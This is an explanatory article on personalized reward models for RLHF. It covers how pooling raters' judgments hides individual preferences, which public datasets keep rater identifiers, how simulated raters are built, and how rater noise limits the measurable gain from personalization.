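# How well personalized reward models predict individual raters' preferences

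## Reward models and what pooling raters leaves out

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to an AI system's response to a prompt. Developers train it on human judgments so that the responses people prefer receive higher scores. They then use the scores to train the AI system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model scores responses in place of people because a chatbot produces far more responses during training than people could grade.

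Most developers train one reward model on all raters' pooled judgments. This generic model predicts what people prefer overall, so it gives a response the same score whether the reader is a physician who wants detail or a teenager who wants two sentences. A personalized reward model bases its score on the person as well as the prompt and response. Researchers have built many personalized models in the last few years and tested whether they predict individual choices better than a generic model does. The results conflict, partly because studies use different baselines.

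### From a choice to a score

Reward models are trained on pairwise comparisons, in which a person, the rater, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines a dataset called MultiPref, in which one prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other leaves the matter to personal preference in 53. The rater only chooses between them, and the numerical scores come later, from fitting the model to the choices.

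The usual link between choices and scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for the two responses, and r(x, y) for the score of y. Then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the long answer about necklaces scores 2 and the short one scores 1, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that a rater will pick the long answer 73% of the time. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%.

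Training uses the formula to infer scores from recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. When the long answer scores 1 point higher than the short one, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the long answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the short one. An optimizer adjusts the model's parameters until the total penalty over all comparisons stops falling. This is logistic regression on score differences.

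The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of quality and recommends other tests, such as held-out pairwise accuracy. To measure this accuracy, researchers set aside some comparisons before training, then count how often the model scores the rater's chosen response higher. Random guessing is right 50% of the time.

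### What disappears with the rater's name

Nothing in the formula refers to the person who chose. Suppose 100 raters judge the necklace pair and 70 of them pick the long answer. The penalty is smallest when the model predicts 70%, which takes a score gap of about 0.85. So a model fitted to pooled judgments learns the average opinion, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, make the assumption explicit:

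P(y preferred to y′ | x) = E_h [ P(y preferred to y′ | x, h) ],

where h is a person and E_h is the average over the population. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes the standard reading of the formula in a similar way, as the choice of an annotator drawn at random.

Two different populations can produce the 70%. In one, every rater picks the long answer seven times out of ten. In the other, 70 raters always pick the long answer and 30 always pick the short one. Both populations produce the same pooled record, and so the same reward model. Personalization would not improve predictions for the first population, but in the second, a model that accounted for each rater's preference would predict every choice correctly. Telling the two apart requires several judgments from the same rater, linked by an identifier.

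Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity a case of "hidden context", meaning something that affects the judgments but is missing from the model's input. They prove that pooled training with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives. This gives little weight to how strong the raters' preferences are. Their hypothetical example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and harms the poorer students a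 great deal. They don't conclude that strong preferences should always win, since catering to whoever has the most extreme tastes could also be dangerous.

Pooling can also favour a response that hardly anyone wants much. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, imagine three equally common types of reader of summaries:

| Type of reader | Short | Medium | Long |
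|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average score. But when the Bradley–Terry formula is applied to each type's scores, the medium summary beats both the short one and the long one in 50.3% of comparisons, which gives it the highest Borda ranking. Type C's mild liking for it outweighs the strong likings of types A and B. Shirali and colleagues work through this example for direct preference optimization, a training method that skips the separate reward model, and note that similar conclusions hold for RLHF. They also prove that a mixture of several people's Bradley–Terry models is not, in general, a Bradley–Terry model, so the pooled model can have the wrong form even if every rater follows the formula exactly.

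Collecting more anonymous data doesn't solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no algorithm can always recover the average utility of responses from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited samples. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, cites a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the hidden types of rater in a mixed population requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices. Recording who made each judgment is a much easier remedy. Barreto and colleagues point out that a non-identifying code number is enough, and that data collectors already have this information.

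Developers often discard more than the raters' names. When several raters judge the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority vote, so a 51-to-49 split is recorded the same way as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both on majority votes and on all the individual labels. Both kinds of model favoured one response about as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Pooling does not make this inevitable, because a model that had properly learned the average opinion would give similar scores to the two responses in an evenly split pair.

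### Choosing before or after the person is known

Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a game to work out how much a model could gain by knowing the person. A player picks one of two responses to a prompt, y or y′. A person h is then drawn at random from the population, and the player scores a point if h prefers the picked response. Let z(h) be the probability that h prefers y.

If the player must pick before the person arrives, the best plan is to pick y when the average of z is at least one half and y′ otherwise, which gives an expected score of max(E z, 1 − E z). If the player meets the person before picking, the best plan is to pick y when that person's own z(h) is at least one half and y′ otherwise, which gives an expected score of E max(z, 1 − z). This second score is never smaller than the first, because the player can always ignore who the person is and pick as before.

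The size of the advantage depends on the population:

| Population | Pick before | Pick after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% always prefer y, 49% always prefer y′ | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 90% always prefer y, 10% always prefer y′ | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 51% pick y six times in ten, 49% pick y′ six times in ten | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Half pick y nine times in ten, half pick y six times in ten | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

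Barreto and colleagues open their paper with a case where users split 51/49 between two answers. A developer who can't tell users apart may always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of them unhappy every time, or may vary the answer in proportion to its popularity, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. Knowing each user's preference removes the problem. With a 90/10 split, the generic answer already suits 90% of users, so knowing their preferences can add only ten percentage points, though that whole gain goes to the tenth of users who would otherwise always get the wrong answer.

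The lower half of the table matters more for real data. If people only slightly prefer their favourite, knowing who they are helps much less, even when the population is evenly split. Knowing the rater helps only when it changes the predicted choice. In the last row, people differ in how strongly they prefer y, but they all lean the same way, so the advantage is zero.

The possible gain from personalization on a dataset is an average over thousands of pairs, some contested and some not. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared personalization methods on datasets with very different levels of disagreement among raters. In TL;DR, a collection of human judgments on summaries of Reddit posts, the majority vote of five raters matched each rater's own choices between 81% and 87% of the time, and nearly all the methods performed about equally well. In P-SOUPS,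 whose creators wrote opposite preferences into simulated raters, the majority vote matched individual choices only 51% to 59% of the time, and the gains from personalization were largest.

### Preferences that exist and preferences a model can learn

The game favors personalization because the player learns the exact value of z(h) as soon as the person arrives. A real model has to estimate the person's preferences from a limited number of past choices on other prompts. A measured gain therefore depends on two quantities that are easy to confuse.

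Dong and colleagues use "room for personalization" to mean the amount of individual preference that exists beyond what raters share. It runs from the accuracy of a generic model to the consistency of the raters themselves, since a person who answers the same question differently on different days limits how accurately anyone can predict their answers. It depends on the people and the prompts, whatever the model.

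The other is how much of that preference a model can learn from one person's data, which depends on the number of judgments and the model's design. If a personalized model shows no gain, the raters may have little individual taste, or the model may have had too few judgments to learn it. The accuracy figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how far a reward model's error on its training data can stray from its error on the whole population. When everyone shares the same preferences, personalizing the model doesn't lower the best error it can reach and generally loosens the bound, so a personalized model may need more data to do as well as a generic one. The bound also depends separately on the number of raters and the number of judgments from each. More judgments from the same raters reduce the error only up to a point, and reducing it further takes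 more raters. This matters most for unseen raters, whose judgments were not in the training data, because a model can predict new choices by the raters it trained on and still fail to predict theirs.

### Why 50% is the wrong yardstick

A personalized reward model can predict held-out choices well above chance even when its terms for individual raters add no measurable accuracy. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) examines a model with 67% accuracy, where guessing gets 50%, using judgments by 200 raters from Community Alignment, a dataset with participants in five countries. An existing reward model, with no training on these raters, predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. Fitting a single scoring rule to the raters' pooled judgments added 3.0 points. Adding terms for each individual changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with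 a spread of 0.19. Of the 17 points above chance, 14 came from taste that these raters share with the people who supplied the existing model's training data, and 3 from taste they share with each other.

The example also shows that the choice of generic model matters. Compared with the existing model, the personalized one would have shown a 3-point gain, all of it due to pooled data. A fair baseline has to train on the same judgments as the personalized model, with only the information about who made them removed.

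*PEBS* (2026) reports results on PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by 1,500 people from 75 countries. A model trained on pooled judgments correctly predicted 64.00% of the choices of raters who were not in its training data. A personalized model that reached 62% on the same comparisons would comfortably beat guessing but do worse than the pooled model, which uses no information about the individual rater.

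The generic baseline isn't always that high. Eldagla and colleagues also simulated raters with opposed tastes to check that their method could detect individual preferences known to exist. For these raters, a single scoring rule for everyone reached 52% accuracy and each rater's own rule reached 91%, so nearly all the improvement over chance came from personalization.

High accuracy can also come from a mistake in the data, and held-out comparisons don't catch it if they contain the same mistake. Eldagla and colleagues found one in the public code for LoRe, a personalization method that Bose and colleagues published in 2025. The code stored the preferred response as ordinary text and the rejected one as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. Held-out accuracy was about 98%, but it fell to about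 59% when both responses were in the same format, level with the existing reward model that LoRe was meant to improve on. A generic model trained on the faulty files could have used the same punctuation, so a comparison with one would probably have shown almost no gain from personalization.

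## Datasets that record who made each judgment

Many public datasets lack the rater identifiers that personalized reward models depend on. HH, a collection that the AI company Anthropic released, has 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators. But Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, note that it contains only aggregated preferences, so nobody can tell which annotator made which choice. Four public datasets do keep the link:

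| Dataset | Raters | Judgments in all | Median per rater | Type of judgment | Do several raters judge the same item? | What else is known about each rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 68,371 rated responses, in 27,172 sets | 19 sets | Rating from 1 to 100 | No | Demographics, personal values, stated preferences |
| Community Alignment | 3,603, in five countries | 233,319 | 67 | Choice of the best of four responses | Yes, ten or more raters on 2,582 prompts | Age, gender, ethnicity; written reasons for 44% of choices |
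| Reddit TL;DR | Usually the five most active workers | 179,000 | – | Choice between two summaries | Yes | Worker identifier |
| Chatbot Arena, 33,000-conversation release | 13,383 | 33,000 | About 2.5 (mean) | Choice between two responses, a tie, or "both are bad" | No | User identifier |

### How researchers collected the judgments

PRISM is the most detailed record of individual raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) recruited its English-speaking participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid studies. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the dataset, describes PRISM's samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues spread the remaining places across other regions, but the full sample still skews white, Western and educated.

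Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their use of chatbots and how much they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity in a response. They also described their values in their own words and wrote instructions for an ideal AI system. Each then held about six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two were about something that mattered to the participant, and two were about a subject that people in the participant's community disagree about.

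In the first turn of a conversation, up to four language models from a pool of 21 answered the same prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that one score would not influence the next. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation and gave two answers at each later turn. Kirk and colleagues told the models to limit answers to 50 words because people's preferences often depend on length. They didn't define a good answer for the participants, since a shared definition would have hidden some of the differences they wanted to record.

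Researchers must convert these ratings into pairwise comparisons to train most reward models. Four rated answers give six pairs and two give one, so using every pair would yield up to 45 comparisons per participant. *PEBS* trains on 26,876 pairs from 1,391 participants, about 19 each, or roughly one pair per set of answers. The count of 45 overstates the information available, because each set of six pairs comes from only four ratings. Later turns also reveal less about taste, since both answers come from the same model and tend to be similar.

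Community Alignment has more judgments per person. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. The annotators chose the best of four responses at each turn of a conversation. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and made 67 choices. Choosing one response over three others yields three pairs, so 67 choices give about 200 pairs. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

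Eldagla and colleagues call Community Alignment a 15,000-participant study, but those 15,000 people answered a separate survey in the Community Alignment paper. The polling company YouGov recruited them, and their answers are not the judgments in the dataset.

Unlike PRISM, the TL;DR data contain many judgments from a few people on a single task. Stiennon and colleagues published them in 2020 to train models that summarize Reddit posts. Several workers compared the same pair of summaries, and the files include each worker's identifier. Following earlier work, Dong and colleagues used only the five workers who had contributed the most, which is too few to represent a population.

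### Does Chatbot Arena identify its voters?

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. Sources disagree on whether its data identify the voters. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) counts 13,383 users in a release of 33,000 conversations, but *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) states that Arena has no persistent user IDs.

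The disagreement comes from how the site identifies people. Visitors don't have to register, as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains, so the operators tell them apart by IP address, the network address of their internet connection. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that the voter field in the vote log the operators published in August 2024 is a scrambled code made from this address.

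An IP address is a poor substitute for an account because someone who votes at home and then on a phone may appear as two people, and colleagues on one office network may appear as one. Still, Chen and colleagues were able to follow 24,508 of the codes for at least a month each.

The releases differ in what they include:

| Release | Votes | Link between one person's votes | Prompts and responses |
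|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 conversations (2023) | 33,000 | User identifier | Included |
| Vote log (August 2024) | 1,799,991 | Scrambled IP address | Not included |
| 140K release (2025) | 135,634 | Shared session | Included |

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports the size of the third release. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes the release's records as judgments grouped into sessions that may each contain several. A session links the votes from one visit, but does not link them to votes the same person casts a week later.

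Ryan and colleagues are therefore right about the release they used. The statement in *PEARL* is too broad if it covers all of Arena's data, but it is accurate in a narrower sense, because a code based on an IP address doesn't reliably identify a person. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy still had good reason to choose PRISM, because they wanted persistent identifiers together with preference profiles, numerical ratings and several responses to each prompt, a combination Arena doesn't offer.

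The 33,000-conversation release is the most useful of the three for training personalized reward models. The vote log is more than 50 times larger but has no text for a model to score. LMSYS-Chat-1M, from the same site, has a million conversations from 210,000 users but no votes.

### Taste mixed with topic

Raters in PRISM and Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so the data reflect what people want to ask. But this mixes differences in taste with differences in topic. Suppose one rater asks about abortion and prefers cautious answers, while another asks for recipes and prefers detailed ones. They may have different tastes, or both may want caution about abortion and detail in recipes. Neither judged the other's answers, so there is no direct way to tell.

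Kirk and colleagues sorted PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics and found that participants' backgrounds modestly predicted which topics they raised. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, and participants in every region outside the United States asked about abortion less often than Americans did. After the researchers accounted for the type of conversation, 11% of the relationships they tested were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

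Topic also affects which model people prefer. In PRISM, the model zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in conversations where participants could choose any topic. Claude-2 showed the reverse pattern. A participant who mostly discussed controversial subjects could therefore appear to personally prefer zephyr-7b even if everyone had the same taste.

Differences in what raters ask about can inflate the measured gain from personalization. Suppose a rater asks for recipes, and a personalized model learns from this that the rater likes step-by-step answers. The model will also do well on the rater's held-out prompts if they are about recipes. A generic model can match it by learning that people like step-by-step answers to recipe questions. If the generic model hasn't learned this well enough, the personalized model will show a gain that has nothing to do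 with individual taste.

An other-person control, which scores a rater's comparisons with a model fitted to someone else, doesn't remove the problem. The other person probably asked about different subjects, so their model may do worse for that reason alone.

In later turns of PRISM conversations, each participant compares answers only from the model they had rated highest, so raters also differ in which model they judge.

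Researchers can reduce the mixing by comparing people who asked nearly the same thing. Kirk and colleagues found groups of almost identical prompts in PRISM. One group, around the question "Does God exist?", included seven religious and seven nonreligious participants. People still differed in the answers they preferred. The comparison works only for questions that several participants happened to ask.

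Community Alignment collects overlapping judgments by design. At least ten annotators judged the same set of responses to each of its 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call it the first preference dataset outside safety with this kind of overlap, although TL;DR also has pairs judged by several workers.

Shared prompts have a drawback too, because raters may have to judge answers to questions they would never ask. Dong and colleagues cite survey research showing that people give less stable answers on subjects they don't care much about. Some of the disagreement on shared prompts may therefore come from indifference. Community Alignment also includes prompts that annotators wrote themselves, which keeps some of the realism of PRISM.

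### Responses that give raters a real choice

A dataset can identify every rater and reveal little about their tastes if the responses they compare are too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If both replies are secular, the rater's choice doesn't show which kind they prefer.

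The 15,000-person survey measured how far ordinary chatbot responses fall short of this variety. In each of the same five countries, 3,000 participants each saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. For most prompts, the responses represented opposite ends of one of two scales from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing physical and economic security to emphasizing self-expression. People in every country differed widely in the responses they chose.

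Zhang, Milli and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, almost all of the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, which matched only 41% of the human preferences. When they sampled four answers from a model, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average.

For Community Alignment, one model was asked to write several responses at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets of responses that included a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. In the dataset itself, three of the four responses in a conversation's first turn were written this way, and the fourth is an ordinary response from the same family of models.

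They also tested whether more varied responses help a chatbot learn a preference. Using PRISM's prompts, they had GPT-4o, a language model, act as a rater who always chose the response closer to a particular value, such as tradition. Chatbots trained on its choices between PRISM's original responses moved little towards that value and beat their untrained versions only about half the time. Chatbots trained on its choices between the more varied responses beat their untrained versions around 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 86% of test comparisons for one scale and 78% for the other, but it judged every condition, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

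The experiment trained chatbots towards one value at a time and didn't test whether a reward model can predict individual people's preferences. Still, its results suggest that PRISM may contain less evidence of individual taste than one would expect from a dataset with 1,500 participants and a long survey.

A gain in accuracy on Community Alignment would show that a model can learn people's tastes when the options differ sharply, as they do in that dataset. Users who choose between two ordinary chatbot answers might benefit much less.

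### Few judgments from each person

Most people in these datasets gave too few judgments to reveal much about their individual preferences. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. When Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark for personalized models, their filters kept only 131 of 13,383 Arena users, with a median of seven pairs each.

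A simple calculation shows how little seven pairs can establish. Suppose a rater picks the shorter response about 70% of the time, and each pair contains a clearly shorter one. The last column gives the chance that a rater with no preference about length would produce a pattern at least as strong by luck:

| Judgments | Shorter response chosen | Chance with no preference |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (filtered Arena user) | 5 | 23% |
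| 19 (median PRISM participant) | 13 | 8% |
| 67 (median Community Alignment annotator) | 47 | Less than 0.1% |

Besides length, a personalized reward model has to learn a rater's preferences about tone, detail, formatting and opinions from the same judgments. Most pairs differ in several of these traits at once, so the choice shows which response the rater preferred but not why. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution.

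Researchers often drop people who gave few judgments. Eldagla and colleagues kept only English-language annotators with at least 50 usable pairs from Community Alignment, then sampled 200 of them, who had a median of 225 pairs each. For PRISM, they kept all 1,029 participants in the training data, with a median of 15 held-out pairs each. Filtering makes individual preferences easier to detect, but the results describe unusually active raters, who may not resemble everyone else.

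### Ratings of safety and harm

Some datasets identify raters who judged whether something was harmful instead of which response was better. DICES (Aroyo et al., 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations with chatbots. Several people rated each conversation, and the data include their demographics. *PluriHarms* (2026) contains ratings of how harmful prompts were and includes the annotators' personal traits. All the annotators were based in the United States and worked in English.

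These datasets are useful for studying disagreement because several people judge the same item, but they are less useful for predicting which of two answers a person would choose. PluriHarms has ratings of prompts only and acknowledges that this leaves out much of the harm that can arise in a real conversation with an AI system.

*PEBS* uses the PluriHarms ratings to test a method for adjusting a model to each rater's use of the scale. It also reports gains on HelpSteer2 and OASST2, but it groups ratings by prompt in HelpSteer2 and by message author in OASST2, not by rater. An improvement on HelpSteer2 is therefore not evidence that the method captures differences between people.

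### Simulated raters

Collecting hundreds of judgments from each of thousands of people is expensive, so many researchers use simulated raters. The simplest kind is a formula. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy describe each of ten artificial users with five numbers between 0 and 1, which stand for tastes such as formality and conciseness. Each response has five matching numbers, and the user's score for it is

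score = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + p₅z₅ + noise,

where the p's describe the user and the z's describe the response. A user with a high number for conciseness gives concise responses higher scores. Eldagla and colleagues built 60 raters on a similar principle, except that their raters could also dislike a quality, and generated 14,400 comparisons from them.

PersonalLLM (Zollo et al., 2024) simulates raters with eight existing reward models. Each model represents one person, who prefers whichever response the model scores higher. Weighted averages of the models' scores represent more people. For example, suppose one model scores a long answer 2 points above a short one, and another scores it 1 point below. A simulated rater who weights the two models equally prefers the long answer by half a point. A rater with one quarter of the weight on the first model and three quarters on the second prefers the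 short answer by a quarter of a point.

P-SOUPS, by Jang and colleagues (2023), starts from written descriptions of what a person wants. The descriptions cover the expertise a response assumes, how much information it gives and its style. Each of these three has two opposite preferences, which makes eight combinations. A language model writes pairs of responses from prompts that describe different combinations. Dong and colleagues tested a version with six simulated raters and 53,000 samples, and a version of PersonalLLM with eight raters and 333,000 samples.

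Simulated raters cost less than real ones, give consistent judgments unless researchers add noise, and have preferences that the researchers know exactly. If a method fails to learn the tastes of simulated raters who strongly disagree, the cause is the method or the amount of data, whereas with real raters the same failure could mean that their tastes barely differ.

Researchers who simulate raters decide how much those raters disagree. In P-SOUPS, raters disagree on nearly every pair by design. The raters in PersonalLLM differ because the eight reward models behind them differ, and those differences may come from training data or model design rather than from differences between people. Dong and colleagues cite an argument that simulations don't have to be perfect to help researchers compare algorithms. That is reasonable, but a large gain on simulated raters doesn't show how much a method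 would help real ones.

Some experiments mix real data with simulated preferences, which makes their results easy to misread. To simulate people changing their minds, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy reversed the ratings of some PRISM participants, so that each person's best response became their worst. On this altered data, their method scored 4 points higher than one that always picks the response with the best predicted rating, and they report this as a result on PRISM. The two methods performed about equally well on the participants' original ratings.

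## Disagreement between people and consistency within a person

A personalized reward model can learn only from differences in what people want. But two people may also pick different responses because one of them was tired, clicked too fast or saw little difference between the responses. With real raters, unlike simulated ones, researchers therefore have to estimate how much of each choice comes from personal taste, and they can't do this reliably from disagreement alone.

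### Two limits on the gain

Dong and colleagues define the room for personalization as the range from the generic model's accuracy up to the raters' own consistency.

Suppose raters judge 100 pairs of responses, and each rater has a settled preference on every pair. On 60 pairs, all raters prefer the same response. On each of the other 40 pairs, 70% of raters prefer one response and 30% prefer the other. When asked, each rater picks the response they prefer 90% of the time and picks the other by mistake 10% of the time.

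The best generic model always predicts the more popular response. On the 60 agreed pairs it is right 90% of the time. On a split pair it is right when a majority rater follows their preference (0.7 × 0.9) or a minority rater slips (0.3 × 0.1), which makes 66%. Its overall accuracy is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 66% = 80.4%.

A perfect personalized model knows every settled preference and misses only the slips, so it scores 90%. The room is 9.6 points.

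The generic model loses ground only with minority raters on split pairs, where it is right 10% of the time instead of 90%. So the room has a simple formula, in which c is how often people follow their settled preference:

room = share of split pairs × size of the minority × (2c − 1) = 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 9.6 points.

Less careful raters leave less room, even when their tastes differ just as much:

| Follows settled preference | Repeats own earlier answer | Best generic model | Perfect personalized model | Room |
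|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 88.0% | 100% | 12.0 points |
| 90% | 82% | 80.4% | 90% | 9.6 points |
| 80% | 68% | 72.8% | 80% | 7.2 points |
| 70% | 58% | 65.2% | 70% | 4.8 points |

A rater who follows a settled preference 90% of the time gives the same answer twice only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because either answer could depart from that preference. A perfect personalized model would predict this rater's answers 90% of the time, better than the rater's own earlier answer does. Researchers who treat the repeat rate as the upper limit on model accuracy may therefore set the limit too low.

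Agreement between different people is an even worse estimate of the limit. In the example, two randomly chosen raters agree on 71.2% of pairs, while a generic model can reach 80.4%. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 71.4% agreement among experts who compared long research reports, with three experts judging each of 5,651 pairs. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these judgments, and concludes that its own model, at 65.68%, has closed most of the gap to that bound. But a model that always predicted the more popular report would normally beat 71.4%, because a second expert also makes mistakes and sometimes has minority preferences.

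### Counting contested pairs

Dong and colleagues describe the disagreement in three datasets with three measures. A pair is contested if any rater's choice differs from the others', and highly contested if at least 30% of the raters depart from the majority. The last measure is how often the majority vote matches each rater's own choices:

| Dataset | Raters | Contested | Highly contested | Majority vote matches each rater | Consistency |
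|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6, simulated | 100% | 98% | 51% to 59% | Perfect by construction |
| TL;DR | 5, real | 49% | 27% | 81% to 87% | Unknown |
| PersonalLLM | 8, simulated | 87% | 16% | 33% to 93% | Perfect by construction |

The majority vote of six raters must match at least half of their choices on average. P-SOUPS is close to that minimum, so its raters disagree nearly as much as six people can. In PersonalLLM, the raters disagree on most pairs, but usually only one or two of the eight dissent. Much of this disagreement comes from one simulated rater, whose choices match the majority vote only 33% of the time. Dong and colleagues call anyone who matches the majority less than 50% of the time a minority user, and a generic model would predict such a person's choices less accurately than a coin toss.

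If all five TL;DR workers judged each pair, the dataset's figures imply they were unanimous on 51% of pairs, split four to one on 22% and split three to two on 27%. The majority vote would then match a worker's choice about 85% of the time, which fits the reported range.

That 85% is inflated because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority. In a three-to-two split, removing one vote from the winning side leaves a tie. Predicting each worker's vote from the majority of the other four, with a coin toss to break ties, is right only about 77% of the time.

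The contested rate rises with the number of raters and with their carelessness, even if they all share the same taste. If each rater independently picks against the shared favorite 10% of the time, five raters will disagree on 41% of pairs and eight raters on 57%. The rates for TL;DR and PersonalLLM are therefore not directly comparable.

If workers were equally careless on every pair, they would produce fewer three-to-two splits than TL;DR has. Close calls would produce many more. For example, if five workers had identical tastes, they might choose at random on the 43% of pairs where the two summaries were about equally good, and each pick the common favorite 97% of the time on the rest. They would then disagree on 48% of pairs and split three to two on 27%, almost exactly the figures for TL;DR, and personalization could not improve predictions of their choices. Five workers with strong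 personal tastes and consistent answers could produce the same counts.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, distinguish two sources of disagreement in preference data. Some prompts allow several good answers, and some pairs of responses are paraphrases of each other. Their three annotators sorted 150 pairs from six datasets and found that 106 of the prompts allowed several correct answers and 26 of the pairs were paraphrases. Taste can explain disagreement about which of several good answers is better, but it can explain much less when the two answers say the same thing.

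### What five busy workers leave out

Dong and colleagues don't compare the five busiest TL;DR workers with the others, so the effect of using only these five has to be inferred. People who have done the same task thousands of times under the same instructions probably judge more alike than newcomers, which would make the measured disagreement too low. Practice may also make them more consistent, which would raise the upper limit on prediction accuracy. These effects would change the measured room for personalization in opposite directions.

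A group of five is also likely to miss rare tastes. If one person in twenty wants something unusual from a summary, there is a 77% chance that none of the five does. The range from 81% to 87% therefore describes only these five experienced workers, and the majority vote could easily do much worse for someone in another group.

No upper limit is available for TL;DR. Dong and colleagues say that consistency is hard to measure without repeated judgments and suggest that it probably doesn't exceed 90%. They draw on a convention in psychology that a good survey has a Cronbach's alpha between 0.7 and 0.9. But alpha measures the reliability of a total or average over many questions or judges, not the share of choices that one person would repeat.

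Even if the true limit were 90%, most of the apparent room for improvement on TL;DR might have nothing to do with individual tastes. The generic model that Dong and colleagues trained was right about 64% of the time, 26 points below that limit. But four workers' votes predict the fifth worker's choice about 77% of the time, with no information about that worker's tastes. A better generic model could therefore in principle gain at least 13 of the 26 points by predicting what these workers like as a group.

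### Asking the same person twice

Repeated judgments can separate taste from noise. Many raters judge the same items, and then judge them all again some time later. Each rating is then a sum:

rating = overall average + item + rater + (rater × item) + noise.

The item term is how good most people find the response. The rater term is how generous this person is in general, which may only reflect how they use the scale. The rater-by-item term is personal taste, or how much more or less this person likes the response, both times, than its general quality and their usual generosity would predict. Noise is whatever changes between the two occasions. Researchers estimate how much of the variance, or spread, of the ratings comes from each term. If each person rates each item only once, researchers can't separate personal taste from noise.

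Netflix ran a contest from 2006 to 2009 for the best predictions of how its customers would rate films. Koren, a member of the winning team, attributed about 33% of the variance in ratings to general tendencies, such as some viewers rating generously and some films being widely liked. He attributed only about 10% to the match between particular viewers and particular films, and 57% remained unexplained. The 10% includes only the personal taste that the team's models found. The 57% may include taste they missed as well as changes of mood, and one rating per viewer and film isn't enough to separate the two. The contest's test set also overrepresented people who had rated few films, whose tastes are harder to learn.

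Faces are easier to study, because people can rate a whole set in one sitting and rate it again a week later. Psychologists had often concluded from high values of Cronbach's alpha that people largely agree about who is attractive. Hönekopp (2006) points out in *Once More* that 80 judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.10 still produce an alpha of 0.90, because averaging over 80 people cancels out most of their differences. Low agreement between judges doesn't prove that tastes differ either. If two judges' ratings correlate at 0.40, and each judge's ratings also correlate at 0.40 with their own a week later, then the two judges share everything that is stable in their ratings.

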